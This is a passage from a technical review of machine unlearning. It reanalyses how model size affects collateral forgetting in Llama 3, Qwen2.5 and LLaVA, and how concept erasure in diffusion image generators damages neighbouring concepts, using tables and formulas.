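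Later studies also tested neighbouring facts and larger models. Most of them dropped the stopping rule and used the same training settings at every size, so the amount of forgetting differed between models. Their tables sometimes allow a fairer comparison than the one their conclusions are based on.

### Rare and popular facts in Llama 3

Borisiuk and colleagues built a benchmark called UNLamb from 11,600 questions about facts in Wikidata, a public database. They ranked the facts by how often people view the subject's Wikipedia page, so the capital of France is a popular fact and the atomic number of hassium is a rare one. They fine-tuned Llama 3 models with 1, 3 and 8 billion parameters (1B, 3B and 8B) on all the questions, then removed either the most popular tenth or the rarest tenth of the facts from the models. The remaining 80% formed the retain set.

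The neighbouring questions came from the facts to be kept. About 200 shared a subject with a removed fact, and about 1,700 shared an answer. For example, if the model has to forget that Paris is the capital of France, another question about France belongs to the first group, and another question with the answer "Paris" belongs to the second. The score is the percentage of words in the correct answer that also appear, in the same order, in the model's answer.

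Borisiuk and colleagues conclude that popular facts are harder to remove from larger models, and that these models often lose related knowledge in the process. They suggest that the 8B model had encoded these facts more deeply, so removing them was more disruptive. The table shows the percentage of its starting score that each model kept after popular facts were removed.

| Method and model | Target | Same subject | Same answer | Retain set |
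|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient ascent, 1B | 22 | 49 | 78 | 60 |
| Gradient ascent, 3B | 11 | 11 | 44 | 26 |
| Gradient ascent, 8B | 19 | 32 | 57 | 41 |
| Gradient difference, 1B | 71 | 100 | 99 | 95 |
| Gradient difference, 3B | 64 | 77 | 95 | 94 |
| Gradient difference, 8B | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| NPO, 1B | 28 | 57 | 84 | 70 |
| NPO, 3B | 66 | 16 | 55 | 37 |
| NPO, 8B | 41 | 77 | 84 | 84 |
| RMU, 1B | 78 | 83 | 90 | 78 |
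| RMU, 3B | 65 | 57 | 84 | 72 |
| RMU, 8B | 88 | 39 | 70 | 60 |

Gradient ascent comes closest to making the three models forget equally, with each keeping between 11% and 22% of the target score. The retain score doesn't rise or fall steadily with model size. The 1B and 8B models forgot almost the same amount, but the 1B model kept more on all three other measures.

The results for the other methods conflict. With NPO, the 8B model forgot more than the 3B model and still kept much more of everything else, which suggests that larger size helps. With RMU, the 8B model forgot the least of the three models and lost the most on every other measure. Gradient difference hardly changed the 8B model.

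For rare facts, the largest model's higher retain score after gradient ascent does not by itself show that it handled removal better, because it also kept more of the target score. It kept 88% of its retain score and 65% of its target score, while the 1B model kept 43% and 12%, and the 3B model kept 39% and 24%.

The smaller models also scored much lower before removal. Even after fine-tuning, the 1B model scored 13 on the retain set and the 3B model 34, compared with 99 for the 8B model. The 60% that the 1B model kept is therefore a drop from 13 to 8. Some of that score may come from guessing common answers, which would also explain why both small models did better on the questions that share an answer with a removed fact. Before removal, they scored only 16 and 21 on the rare facts.

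Borisiuk and colleagues acknowledge this problem and describe 8 billion parameters as the minimum meaningful size for studying popularity. They therefore have only one usable size in this family, which is not enough to show a trend. They also tested Gemma 7B, a model of similar size from another family. Under the same settings, gradient ascent reduced Llama 8B's score on popular facts from 100 to 19, but Gemma 7B's only from 91 to 85.

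### A trade-off curve for one of the models

A small change in the settings could have changed the ranking of the three sizes. When Borisiuk and colleagues used gradient ascent to remove 15% of the facts from the 8B model, doubling the learning rate cut the score on rare target facts from 94 to 2 and the retain score from 99 to 4. For popular facts, the size of the forget set had a similar effect. At the standard learning rate, a 5% set left the target score at 99, while a 15% set reduced both the target and retain scores to zero.

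They also varied λ, the weight of the retain term in gradient difference, which gives several points on the 8B model's trade-off curve:

| λ | Rare facts: target score | Rare facts: retain score | Popular facts: target score | Popular facts: retain score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 71 | 90 | 23 | 54 |
| 0.2 | 74 | 92 | 38 | 78 |
| 0.3 | 77 | 94 | 68 | 94 |
| 0.4 | 80 | 96 | 92 | 99 |
| 0.6 | 82 | 97 | 98 | 100 |

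At λ = 0.1, removing popular facts did far more damage, but it also removed far more of the target. The closest match in forgetting is between a score of 71 for rare facts and 68 for popular ones. At those points, the retain score was 90 after removing rare facts and 94 after removing popular ones, so removing popular facts did no more damage when forgetting was about equal. Removing popular facts was much more sensitive to the choice of λ, which supports the warning in the paper that developers have to tune it more carefully.

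On the same curve, the 8B model at λ = 0.3 kept 68% of its score on popular target facts and 95% of its retain score. At the standard setting, the 3B model kept 64% and 94%, and the 1B model kept 71% and 95%. So when the three models had lost about a third of their score on the target facts, they had lost almost the same share of their retain score, 5% to 6%.

This comparison is the best matched in the study and shows no effect of size, but it covers only light removal. The 1B model lost less than one point on the retain set, too little to mean much. Gradient difference also trains the model on the retain set, which protects the facts used in this comparison. The tests of λ did not include the questions with a shared subject, on which the 1B and 3B models had differed by 23 percentage points.

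### General knowledge after removing popular facts

Larger models did better on MMLU. Borisiuk and colleagues also used HellaSwag, in which a model chooses the most sensible continuation of a short description. The table shows how many points each model lost after popular facts were removed.

| Method | MMLU, 1B | MMLU, 3B | MMLU, 8B | HellaSwag, 1B | HellaSwag, 3B | HellaSwag, 8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
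| Gradient ascent | 4.9 | 2.2 | 1.1 | 3.3 | 4.3 | 3.9 |
| Gradient difference | 4.5 | 1.6 | 0.4 | 3.4 | 4.5 | 4.4 |
| NPO | 4.8 | 2.0 | 0.8 | 3.3 | 4.3 | 3.9 |
| RMU | 8.3 | 2.0 | 2.1 | 3.4 | 4.1 | 3.6 |

After gradient ascent, the models lost 26%, 6% and 3% of their above-chance scores on MMLU, from smallest to largest, so the larger models' advantage does not come from their higher starting scores. The order was the same when rare facts were removed. There was no such pattern on HellaSwag, where the 1B model lost the fewest points.

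However, removal may not have caused all of these losses. Gradient difference left the 8B model's answers to the UNLamb questions almost unchanged, but the model's HellaSwag score still fell by 4.4 points. The 1B model lost nearly the same amount on MMLU under the first three methods, although it kept 22% of the target score under one and 71% under another. If removal had caused the MMLU losses, they should have varied more. Some of the losses may come from the extra training or from differences in how the researchers ran the tests.

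The paper's figures are also inconsistent. The 8B model scored 65% to 67% on MMLU after 10% of the facts were removed, but another table gives 52% to 55% after only 5% were removed, which should have done less harm. The trend on MMLU is therefore modest evidence that larger models retain general knowledge better.

### Higher scores after removal in Qwen2.5

Di Gennaro and colleagues tested four sizes of Qwen2.5, from 0.5 to 7 billion parameters, and interpret their results as showing a better trade-off in larger models. They fine-tuned each model on TOFU's invented authors, then removed a tenth of the data with each of two methods, SimNPO and their own MASC. MASC's stopping rule applies the same test of forgetting at every size.

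They fitted a curve to the usefulness score that remained after removal, with N as the number of parameters in billions:

usefulness after MASC ≈ 0.445 · N^0.157

usefulness after SimNPO ≈ 0.466 · N^0.149

According to these formulas, usefulness rose from the smallest model to the largest, from about 0.40 to 0.60 with MASC and from 0.42 to 0.62 with SimNPO. Target scores changed much less. After MASC, the fitted score went from 0.39 to 0.41 on the original questions and from 0.32 to 0.29 on the reworded ones. Individual target scores fluctuated around these curves, but the amount of forgetting varied less across model sizes than in most of the UNLamb comparisons.

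The larger models may also have been more useful before the removal, but Di Gennaro and colleagues do not report that starting score for each size. They do report that how well a model had learned the answers to be removed grew in proportion to N^0.269, so the 7B model's score was about twice the 0.5B model's. The authors to be kept came from the same dataset and the same fine-tuning, so the larger models had probably learned them better too.

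After removal, the largest model's usefulness score was about one and a half times the smallest model's. If the ratio was similar before removal, both models lost about the same share of their usefulness, but if it was closer to two, the largest model lost a bigger share. The learning scores can't show which happened, because the usefulness score combines several measures.

The equal target scores are also hard to interpret. Before fine-tuning on TOFU, the 0.5B model scored 0.20 on the original questions and the 7B model scored 0.43, although neither could have known anything about invented authors. Part of the score evidently depends on phrasing an answer in the expected way. After removal, the small model still scored about twice as high as it had before fine-tuning, while the large model's score was again close to its starting value.

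This could mean that the small model had kept more of the target. But a reference model retrained without the target would also have learned the expected phrasing from the other authors. In the same paper, a 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 retrained this way scored 0.40. Similar references for each size of Qwen2.5 would show whether the models forgot equally and how much of the lost usefulness was unavoidable.

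*Reinforcement Unlearning via Group Relative Policy Optimization* (2026) tested three sizes of Qwen2.5, from 0.5 to 3 billion parameters, with a method that rewards a model during training for avoiding a target such as Stephen King. Five measures of general usefulness stayed stable at every size. However, larger models kept more of the target on all three tests of forgetting, so the stable usefulness doesn't show that size made removal more selective.

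### LLaVA before and after removal

Researchers often test removal in vision-language models, which take pictures as well as text, by teaching them about invented people. *Before Forgetting, Learn to Remember* (Kwon, Kim and colleagues, 2026) reports that models fine-tuned on two existing benchmarks had never properly learned the facts they were supposed to forget. Their forgetting scores therefore mean little, as do those of the smallest Llama models on rare facts.

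Kwon and colleagues created a benchmark, ReMem, with 100 pictures and 100 questions for each of 20 invented people. After fine-tuning on it, LLaVA-1.5 answered 91.5% of the questions exactly right at 7 billion parameters and 96.4% at 13 billion. They then removed a fifth of the data from both models, using the same learning rate and number of passes. The table gives the percentage of correct answers to questions that name the person, for four of the five methods.

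| Method | Removed people, 7B | Removed people, 13B | Other people, 7B | Other people, 13B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient ascent | 27.1 | 40.0 | 56.7 | 68.3 |
| Gradient difference | 28.6 | 40.7 | 74.6 | 78.1 |
| NPO | 21.8 | 36.1 | 50.5 | 63.0 |
| DPO | 42.1 | 44.6 | 71.4 | 64.7 |

With the first three methods, the larger model retained more about other people but also more about the people it was meant to forget. Dividing the drop in score on other people by the drop on the removed people roughly corrects for the difference in forgetting. If both groups started at each model's overall score (91.5% for the smaller model and 96.4% for the larger), gradient ascent lowered the score on other people by 0.54 points for each point of forgetting in the smaller model and 0.50 in the larger. The figures for gradient difference are 0.27 and 0.33. The differences between the models are small and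 point in opposite directions.

DPO, which here trains the model to prefer a replacement answer, came closest to making the two models forget the target equally. The larger model kept slightly more of the target and scored nearly 7 points lower on the other people. It had also started with a higher score on them, so it was less selective by any of the usual measures.

General ability followed a different pattern. Kwon and colleagues tested it with MMBench, a broad multiple-choice exam about pictures. Across all five methods, the 7B model lost 0.6 to 2.6 points and the 13B model lost 0.3 to 0.7. Even with DPO, the larger model lost less, 0.7 points compared with 1.7. The toy calculation about width predicted that general ability and close neighbours would differ in this way, but a single pair of models is weak support for it, especially since the two also differ in depth.

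Kwon and colleagues suggest that the larger model resists removal because it stores each fact in more places, but they did not look for these copies. The result does fit what Krishnan and colleagues saw in much smaller models, where increasing the size left more of a removed biography intact even though the answers were suppressed.

A second measure of forgetting complicates the comparison. For each question, Kwon and colleagues ranked the true answer among all the answers of that type in the dataset, by the probability the model assigned to each. The most probable answer scores 100 and the least probable 0, so a random ranking would average 50. After gradient ascent, the 7B model scored 52.3 and the 13B model 53.4. By this measure, the two models forgot about equally, and the larger one retained more about the other people.

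But the 13B model still answered 40% of the direct questions about the removed people correctly, so its near-random ranking can't mean it had lost the facts. The ranking test used differently worded prompts, such as the beginning of a sentence about the person's job, and removal may have affected the model's responses to those prompts more than its answers to the questions. Whether the two model sizes were matched therefore depends on the wording of the prompts.

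### Runs with exactly equal forgetting

*What Does It Mean to Forget a Person?* (Sun, Li and colleagues, 2026) compared more sizes. The researchers taught vision-language models about 60 invented people, then removed one or five of them. The models included Qwen3-VL with 2, 4 and 8 billion parameters and LLaVA-1.5 with 7 and 13 billion. Among their methods, MMUnlearner distinguished most clearly between the people to be removed and the others. It uses gradients to find the weights that matter most for the target, and changes those weights in the language part of the model, the vision part or both.

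When the method removed five people by changing the language weights, the 8B Qwen model answered 64% of direct questions about the other people, compared with 94% for the 4B model. It also answered fewer questions about the removed people, 14% compared with 45%. Because the removal was more complete in the 8B model, the lower score for the other people does not by itself show that greater size makes removal much less selective.

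A few other runs happened to end with equal scores on the target. The table shows three such pairs and one near match, with scores in per cent. The middle column is for questions that require naming the person from a detail, document or picture.

| Run and model | Direct questions about removed people | Naming the removed people | Direct questions about other people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five people, language weights: LLaVA 7B | 42.4 | 11.8 | 94.5 |
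| Five people, language weights: LLaVA 13B | 42.4 | 21.8 | 94.6 |
| One person, vision weights: Qwen 4B | 23.8 | 31.8 | 69.5 |
| One person, vision weights: Qwen 8B | 23.8 | 4.5 | 64.5 |
| One person, both sets of weights: Qwen 4B | 28.6 | 40.9 | 72.6 |
| One person, both sets of weights: Qwen 8B | 28.6 | 4.5 | 68.0 |
| Five people, language weights: Qwen 2B | 40.0 | 40.9 | 79.5 |
| Five people, language weights: Qwen 4B | 44.8 | 49.1 | 93.7 |

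Before removal, every model answered nearly all the direct questions correctly, so unequal starting scores can't explain these results. The two LLaVA models kept the same share of their knowledge about other people. In the Qwen family, the 4B model did much better than the 2B model at a similar level of forgetting, and the 8B model did about 5 points worse than the 4B model. Sun and colleagues conclude that scale changes the trade-off in ways that don't carry over between model families.

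The middle column shows that models with equal scores on direct questions can have forgotten different amounts. The 4B model could still name the removed person in seven or nine of 22 cases, and the 8B model in only one. The 8B model's extra damage may therefore have come from a more thorough removal. The removal may even have gone too far, since the 8B model had named the person in three of the 22 cases before it learned anything about the invented people. A model can do that by reading the name in a document.

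In the LLaVA pair, the larger model could still name more of the removed people and was no better at retaining other knowledge, which counts slightly against it.

Sun and colleagues found a similar gap between the two directions in individual facts. After the five-person removal with language weights, the Qwen 4B model recalled 40% of the facts in a test set when given the person, but named the person every time when given the same facts. The 8B model recalled 4% of the facts and named the person 60% of the time. Studies that match models on only one direction could therefore reach different conclusions depending on which direction they use.

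The remaining people are close neighbours of the removed people in that the questions about both groups have the same wording. Apart from some recorded relationships and a few shared details, such as nationality, the two groups have little in common. The study reports no scores for general ability, so it can't show whether general ability follows a steadier trend than knowledge of the remaining people.

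### Models above 13 billion parameters

*KnowledgeSmith* (Luo, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) went well beyond these sizes, testing 13 models with 1 to 123 billion parameters. One comparison stayed within the Llama 3 family, at 1, 3, 8 and 70 billion. The researchers generated questions about biology, economics, history and physics, then changed the models' knowledge with between one and 10,000 training examples. For removal they used ReLearn, which teaches the model a replacement for the old fact.

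Luo and colleagues report that small models changed after a few examples but became unstable. Larger models needed more examples, and once changed they preserved unrelated knowledge better. However, the comparison does not match the models by how much they changed, and a model that changes less for a given number of examples should also lose less of everything else.

The scores make matching difficult. The questions had four options, so guessing would give 25%. In the Llama comparison for removal, accuracy stayed between about 16% and 23% at every size and amount of data. When all the scores are below the guessing level, differences of a few points can't show which model learned the replacement or lost the original fact more completely. In a separate test of the 8B model, accuracy on unrelated subjects stayed near 63%, but unrelated knowledge is easy to preserve if the training has little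 effect on the target.

*KnowledgeSmith* also includes many tests that count a change spreading to related facts as correct, whereas in concept removal such a change is usually damage. For example, a model that learns that Lyon has replaced Paris as the capital of France should also stop placing the Eiffel Tower in the capital. The results on related facts therefore can't show whether a 70-billion-parameter model would keep its knowledge of neighbouring concepts when one is removed.

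The study does show that researchers can run removal on models of this size. *SoK* (2025), a survey of removal methods for language models, says that tests on much larger models are essential for real-world use but bring new problems of cost and design. A useful next step would be to test a family of models that includes one with 70 billion parameters, stopping the removal at several degrees of forgetting in each model and measuring the effect on closely related concepts separately from the effect on general ability.

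### The size comparisons side by side

The table summarises the direction of each result as model size increases. "Neighbours" covers related facts and other people from the same dataset.

| Study | Model sizes | Was forgetting matched? | Neighbours | General quality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jang and colleagues | GPT-Neo, 125 million to 2.7 billion | Yes, by a stopping rule | Not tested | Better with size |
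| Borisiuk and colleagues | Llama 3, 1 to 8 billion | Only for a few runs | No steady direction | Better on MMLU, no trend on HellaSwag |
| Di Gennaro and colleagues | Qwen2.5, 0.5 to 7 billion | Roughly, judged by answers | Higher combined usefulness score, but starting scores unknown | Not separated from the combined score |
| *Reinforcement Unlearning via Group Relative Policy Optimization* | Qwen2.5, 0.5 to 3 billion | No, larger models kept more of the target | Not reported | Stable at every size |
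| Kwon and colleagues | LLaVA-1.5, 7 and 13 billion | No, except nearly with DPO | Better with most methods, worse with DPO | Better with size |
| Sun and colleagues | Qwen3-VL, 2 to 8 billion | In two pairs of runs, on direct questions | Best at 4 billion | Not reported |
| Sun and colleagues | LLaVA-1.5, 7 and 13 billion | In one pair of runs, on direct questions | No difference | Not reported |
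| Luo and colleagues, *KnowledgeSmith* | Llama 3, 1 to 70 billion | No | No usable comparison | Reported as better with size |

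## Damage to neighbouring concepts in image generators

Many of the best-known experiments on concept erasure use a single image generator, Stable Diffusion 1.4, so they show more about which neighbouring concepts are damaged, and why, than about the effect of model size. However, one recent study ran the same erasure on three generators of very different sizes.

### How a prompt reaches the picture

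A diffusion model starts from random noise and removes some of it at each of 30 to 50 steps until a picture remains. A text encoder turns each word of the prompt into a list of numbers, c. The image network's cross-attention layers multiply each list by two grids of weights to get a key, W_k·c, and a value, W_v·c. Each region of the unfinished picture produces another list, called a query. The better a region's query matches a word's key, the more of that word's value the layer adds to the region. For the prompt "a cat on a sofa", the keys roughly determine where the cat goes and the values what appears there. The layers use the same two grids for the word "lynx", so an edit to them that changes the result for "cat" can also change the result for "lynx".

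### Training the model away from a concept

Erased Stable Diffusion (ESD), the method that harmed sheep and ibex when it removed goats, comes from Gandikota, Materzyńska and colleagues (2023), in *Erasing Concepts from Diffusion Models*. At each step, a diffusion model predicts the noise in the current picture. ESD uses a frozen copy of the original model to make two predictions, ε_c with the concept as the prompt and ε₀ with no prompt. It then trains the model to predict, for that concept,

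ε₀ − η · (ε_c − ε₀)

The difference in brackets is what the concept adds to the prediction, and η sets how strongly training reverses it. If one number in the prediction is 2 without a prompt and 5 with the prompt "cat", the new target at η = 1 is −1.

ESD trains towards a fixed target computed from a frozen copy of the model, whereas gradient ascent has no such target. But ESD's formula includes no other concept, so nothing in it preserves the neighbours. The damage to them depends on which weights the training changes. When Gandikota and colleagues erased Van Gogh's style by training only the cross-attention weights, other artists' styles hardly changed. When they trained the remaining weights instead, many other styles lost features they shared with Van Gogh's. The remaining weights help to draw a concept whether or not the prompt names it, while the cross-attention version acts mainly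 when the prompt contains the artist's name, which partly explains why it does less damage. The researchers recommend the cross-attention version for named artists and the other for nudity, which can appear in response to prompts that never mention it.

### Solving for new weights directly

Gandikota, Orgad and colleagues (2023), in *Unified Concept Editing in Diffusion Models*, replaced training with a calculation that takes less than a minute. Unified Concept Editing (UCE) looks for the grid of weights W that minimises

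Σ over erased concepts ‖W·c − v*‖² + Σ over preserved concepts ‖W·c − W_old·c‖²

Here v* is the output the original weights gave for a replacement, such as "art" for a painter's name. The first sum pulls each erased concept towards its replacement, and the second holds a chosen list of other concepts where they were. The best W has an exact formula:

W = (Σ v*·cᵀ + Σ W_old·c·cᵀ) · (Σ c·cᵀ)⁻¹

The first two sums cover the erased and the preserved concepts respectively, and the last covers both.

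This formula gives the effect on a neighbour. Suppose the three animals used earlier have text embeddings of (0.6, 0.8) for the cat, (1, 0) for the lion and (0.8, 0.6) for the lynx. Suppose also that the edit weakly preserves every direction, with a strength of 0.1. The table shows how far each animal's output moves, as a share of the full distance from "cat" to the replacement.

| Animal | Nothing else on the preserved list | Lion on the preserved list |
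|---|---|---|
| Cat | 91% | 87% |
| Lynx | 87% | 68% |
| Lion | 55% | 7% |

Without a list of concepts to preserve, removing the cat changes each of the other animals in proportion to its overlap with the cat. Listing the lion protects it almost completely but helps the unlisted lynx much less, which is the same pattern seen with retain sets in the language models.

The method also damages ordinary images when it erases too many artists. Gandikota and colleagues took 1,000 artists, erased some and preserved the rest, then generated pictures from ordinary captions. With 100 artists erased, the score for how well pictures matched their captions fell only from 31.3 to 30.1. With 500 erased, it fell to 21.1, and the pictures became far less realistic. This may be due to crowding, because a text embedding in Stable Diffusion 1.4 has only 768 numbers to distinguish all these artists from one another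 and from everything else. The original weights already satisfy every "preserve" condition, so only the erased artists push the weights away from their original values.

### Which neighbours suffer

Amara and colleagues built the EraseBench benchmark from more than 100 concepts linked in four ways. The table averages over 8 to 15 erased concepts for each kind of link. Each cell gives the percentage of target pictures that CLIP still recognised, followed by the percentage for the neighbours.

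| Link | Before erasure | Receler | MACE | AdvUnlearn |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Similar appearance (cat and tiger) | 86.5 / 85.0 | 8.1 / 65.4 | 15.6 / 66.4 | 8.7 / 64.3 |
| Similar painters (Van Gogh and Cézanne) | 72.3 / 69.0 | 8.7 / 22.8 | 20.2 / 49.2 | 14.5 / 27.4 |
| Same wider category (goldfish and koi) | 83.3 / 92.1 | 4.2 / 36.7 | 13.9 / 66.9 | 7.4 / 60.1 |
| Often mentioned together (sun and moon) | 88.3 / 88.5 | 10.3 / 57.5 | 11.3 / 70.7 | 9.3 / 64.6 |

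Erasing a painter with Receler or AdvUnlearn did the most damage: neighbouring painters lost 67% and 60% of their starting score, respectively. Erasing Hieronymus Bosch, for instance, worsened imitations of Albrecht Altdorfer. Concepts that are merely mentioned together, such as the sun and the moon, lost 20% to 35%, about as much as concepts that look alike. This is probably because they share many captions, though few visual features.

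After erasure with UCE, the recognition rate for similar-looking neighbours was 82.7%, almost as high as before. But CLIP still recognised 41.8% of the targets, and 68.3% of pictures prompted with synonyms such as "kitten". Receler reduced the rate for synonyms to 20%. UCE therefore does little damage to neighbours partly because it erases a word more than the thing it refers to.

*Side Effects of Erasing Concepts from Diffusion Models* tested this gap between a word and the thing it names on a larger scale, using 5,056 prompts that combine 79 everyday objects with sizes, colours and materials, as in "a small red wooden car". After researchers erased a broad category such as "vehicle", members such as cars still appeared in more than 80% of cases, across six categories. The same methods also damaged concepts that were meant to be kept. Recognition of these fell from 92% to between 53% and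 67%, and erasing "red car", for example, harmed "red bus".

The study also found that erasing an object can cause its attributes to appear on other objects, which a count of recognisable objects would miss. After "couch" is erased, a prompt for a blue couch and a potted plant may produce a blue plant, because the colour in the prompt still affects the image and attaches to whatever else is there. This leakage was more common than in the unedited model, with rates of 17% to 26% depending on the erasure method.

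UCE did better than ESD on both measures in this benchmark. It left 30.0% of the targets recognisable, compared with 32.8% for ESD, and kept 66.9% of the other concepts, compared with 53.9%. The two methods removed nearly the same share of the targets, so the loss of other concepts depends partly on the method.

### A map of mutual damage

Most benchmarks use neighbours chosen in advance. Bui, Vu and colleagues (2025), in *Fantastic Targets for Concept Erasure in Diffusion Models*, instead erased concepts one at a time and measured the effect on all 25 concepts in their test set, which covered five groups: dog breeds, vehicles, musical instruments, buildings and equipment. They generated 500 pictures per concept and counted how often an image classifier placed the right label among its top five. They treated the results as a graph, with an arrow from each erased concept to each concept that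 its removal damaged.

The graph is sparse, and nearly all the strong arrows connect concepts in the same group. Erasing the English springer, a dog breed, harmed the other four breeds but left most of the vehicles and buildings unharmed. Erasing one concept can also harm a second much more than erasing the second harms the first. The gradient calculation for a single step gives a reason to expect this asymmetry, because it divides the overlap of the two concepts' gradients by the squared size of the erased concept's gradient, which differs between concepts.

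The two exceptions were bell cotes (small shelters for church bells) and oboes, which the model drew less well whatever was erased, including Taylor Swift and Van Gogh's style. The original model had drawn them recognisably only about 60% of the time, compared with nearly 100% for most of the other concepts. On Stable Diffusion 2.1, which is about the same size but has a different text encoder, the damage was again local, and the exceptions were bell cotes and projectors. Weakly learned concepts seem vulnerable even when they are far from the erased one. If a smaller generator has more of them, its damage could spread further for that reason alone.

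Bui and colleagues also found that the choice of replacement concept affects both the erasure and the damage to other concepts. They erased the same concept seven times, each time redirecting it to a different replacement. A synonym did the least harm to other concepts but barely erased the target. An unrelated concept and an empty prompt both did more harm, in similar amounts. The best results came from redirecting the target to a close relative, such as English springers to Clumber spaniels or garbage trucks to moving vans. Under the UCE formula, every neighbour moves by a share of the distance between the target's output and the replacement's, so a close relative should disturb neighbours less. Bui and colleagues' method, Adaptive Guided Erasure, searches for such a replacement automatically. It favours concepts that the edit would disturb most while avoiding any that produce nearly the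 same picture as the target.

### The argument that overlap limits every method

*You Can't Have It Both Ways* (Wang, Ebrahimpour-Boroojeny and colleagues, 2026) argues that no method can avoid this damage completely. The paper describes each concept by the activations it produces in one cross-attention layer halfway through denoising. The activations for horses form one region, and those for donkeys form another that partly overlaps it. If horses are the concept to be removed, the overlap coefficient κ is the fraction of the horse region that other concepts also cover.

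κ was estimated from 50 generated activations for each concept. A horse's activation counted as shared if some neighbour's activation was at least as close to it as horses' activations typically are to one another. The estimates of κ were 0.89 for dogs, 0.82 for bears, 0.81 for horses, 0.77 for cats and 0.27 for castles.

The argument has three steps. Suppose that after erasure, no prompt produces the target with a probability above ε, and that moving an activation by a distance of 1 changes the probability of a concept by at most L. To bring the target from certainty down to ε, the edit must then move its activations by at least (1 − ε)/L. A fraction κ of the target's region also belongs to other concepts, so the edit moves some of their activations too. The average movement across the other concepts must therefore be at least

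κ · (1 − ε) / L

If κ is above zero, perfect erasure with no movement elsewhere is impossible.

The bound is weaker than the paper's title suggests. It applies to how far activations move, and L only limits the effect a movement can have, so a large movement might do little visible harm. The paper's measurements show that similar movements can do very different amounts of harm. When erasing the dog, ESD moved the neighbours' activations by an average of 235, and a more aggressive method, STEREO, moved them by 257. Yet the neighbours kept 93.5% of their original score under ESD and 1.8% under STEREO.

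The bound also depends heavily on its assumptions. One requires a successful edit to move every activation in the target's region, including any that come from prompts about donkeys. But an edit could treat a horse prompt and a donkey prompt differently because their text differs, even if both produce the same activation in the chosen layer. κ also counts activations as shared when they are only close, and two close groups of points can often still be separated in a layer with hundreds of dimensions. Finally, κ measures how much of the horse's region is covered, whereas the bound averages over prompts for all other concepts, most of which may be far from that region. Getting from κ to this average clearly requires a regularity assumption, and the full proof adds one.

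The experimental evidence for a trade-off is better. Wang and colleagues tested 13 methods on the five targets. The table shows average percentages for six of the methods. Indirect prompts suggest the target without naming it, such as "a jockey at the racetrack" for a horse.

| Method | Target removed with direct prompts | Target appears with indirect prompts | Neighbours kept |
|---|---|---|---|
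| Original model | 0 | 58.7 | 100 |
| STEREO | 99.8 | 3.5 | 18.0 |
| SLD | 99.6 | 0.5 | 58.8 |
| RECE | 99.4 | 3.0 | 56.1 |
| AdvUnlearn | 98.5 | 9.0 | 71.5 |
| SEOT | 82.6 | 24.5 | 85.1 |
| UCE | 80.6 | 10.5 | 88.6 |

None of the 13 methods removed more than 90% of the target on average while keeping more than 80% of the neighbours. TRUST, which trains only the units most associated with the target, came closest, removing 94.2% of the target and keeping 76.4% of the neighbours. Among the four methods that removed over 99% of the target, the share of neighbours kept ranged from 18.0% for STEREO to 71.9% for CPE, which was designed to protect them. Much of the damage done by the most damaging methods was therefore avoidable, whatever the theoretical minimum damage may be.

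The evidence that κ predicts the damage is mixed. It predicts the damage well for STEREO, where the neighbours' activations moved 3.4 times as far for dogs as for castles and κ is 3.3 times as large. The neighbours' scores under STEREO also fell steadily as κ rose. With ESD, however, the dog's neighbours kept 93.5% of their score and the castle's only 83.0%, although κ is much higher for the dog. This may be partly because ESD removed less of the dog (75%) than of the castle (88%).

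Across five further targets, from snakes (κ = 0.37) to cars (κ = 0.83), the average neighbour score fell as κ rose, as predicted, but only from 65.0 to 58.8. Individual runs give the best sign that low overlap helps. Among the runs reported by concept, the only ones to pass both 90% removal and 80% preservation were on castles and snakes, the two targets with the lowest κ.

### Methods designed to spare the neighbours

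Upman, Jain and Gowda (2026), in *Erasing Without Collateral Damage*, accept that concepts overlap and try to leave the shared part alone. They start from AdaVD, an earlier method that acts while the picture is being generated and changes no weights. Whenever a word's value v points in nearly the same direction as the target's value t, AdaVD subtracts the part of v that lies along t. This is the deletion of the whole cat direction considered earlier, which costs the lion its feline features. Their method, CARE, subtracts along a different direction:

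d = Σ⁻¹ · t, where Σ = average over kept concepts of b·bᵀ + s·I

new value = v − δ · (⟨d, v⟩ / ⟨d, d⟩) · d

Each b is the value of a kept concept, I is the identity matrix, s is a small positive number and δ is a gate that opens when v resembles t. Multiplying by Σ⁻¹ shrinks t along the directions where the kept concepts have large components, so what remains is mostly specific to the target. When s is large, the kept concepts no longer affect the result and CARE becomes AdaVD.

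The same three animals show the effect. With the lion as the only kept concept, s = 0.2 and the gate fully open, each animal loses this share of its squared length:

| Animal | Subtracting along the whole cat direction | CARE |
|---|---|---|
| Cat | 100% | 75% |
| Lynx | 92% | 48% |
| Lion | 36% | 1.5% |

CARE protects the lion concept almost completely and the lynx concept partly, but it also leaves a quarter of the cat concept, nearly all of it in the direction the cat shares with the lion.

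Upman and colleagues varied s while erasing two celebrities from Stable Diffusion 1.4, producing a trade-off curve between a target score and a damage score. The target score measures how well pictures match the erased name, and is about 30 for the unedited model. The damage score measures how much pictures of another celebrity differ from the originals. Lower is better for both scores.

| Setting | Bruce Lee: target score | Tom Cruise: damage | Melania Trump: target score | Anne Hathaway: damage |
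|---|---|---|---|---|
| s = 0.05 | 29.99 | 4.09 | 29.46 | 4.21 |
| s = 0.10 | 30.01 | 4.42 | 29.39 | 4.35 |
| s = 0.20 | 17.19 | 6.53 | 21.59 | 5.09 |
| s = 0.50 | 17.27 | 7.56 | 21.17 | 5.64 |
| s = 1.00 | 17.65 | 10.06 | 20.99 | 5.33 |
| AdaVD | 18.95 | 11.72 | 22.33 | 6.93 |

At s = 0.20, CARE erased both people more thoroughly than AdaVD and did less damage. AdaVD could not have matched this trade-off just by erasing less. CARE still had a trade-off of its own, because lowering s from 0.20 to 0.10 reduced the damage a little further but made the erasure fail almost completely.

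If the kept concepts are too similar to the target, the protected directions include ones that need to be removed. When the kept concepts were closely related to Bruce Lee, the target score rose from 17.19 to 22.88 and the damage to Tom Cruise rose from 6.53 to 9.98. CARE also did less well with several targets at once. When it erased Snoopy and Mickey Mouse together, it did less damage than AdaVD to every other concept tested, but it left Mickey's target score at 22.55, compared with 19.93 for AdaVD. That result could be a different point on the same trade-off between erasure and damage.

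*Neighbor-Aware Localized Concept Erasure in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* restores the shared part after subtracting it. The method first searches Wikipedia titles for concepts close to the target, then replaces the cross-attention weights by

(I − a·T + b·N·T) · W_old

T picks out the target's directions in the text embedding, and N picks out its neighbours' directions. The term with a removes the target, and the term with b restores any part of the target that lies along the neighbours' directions. Two further stages locate regions of the picture where the target still attracts attention, weaken that attention and set the features there to zero.

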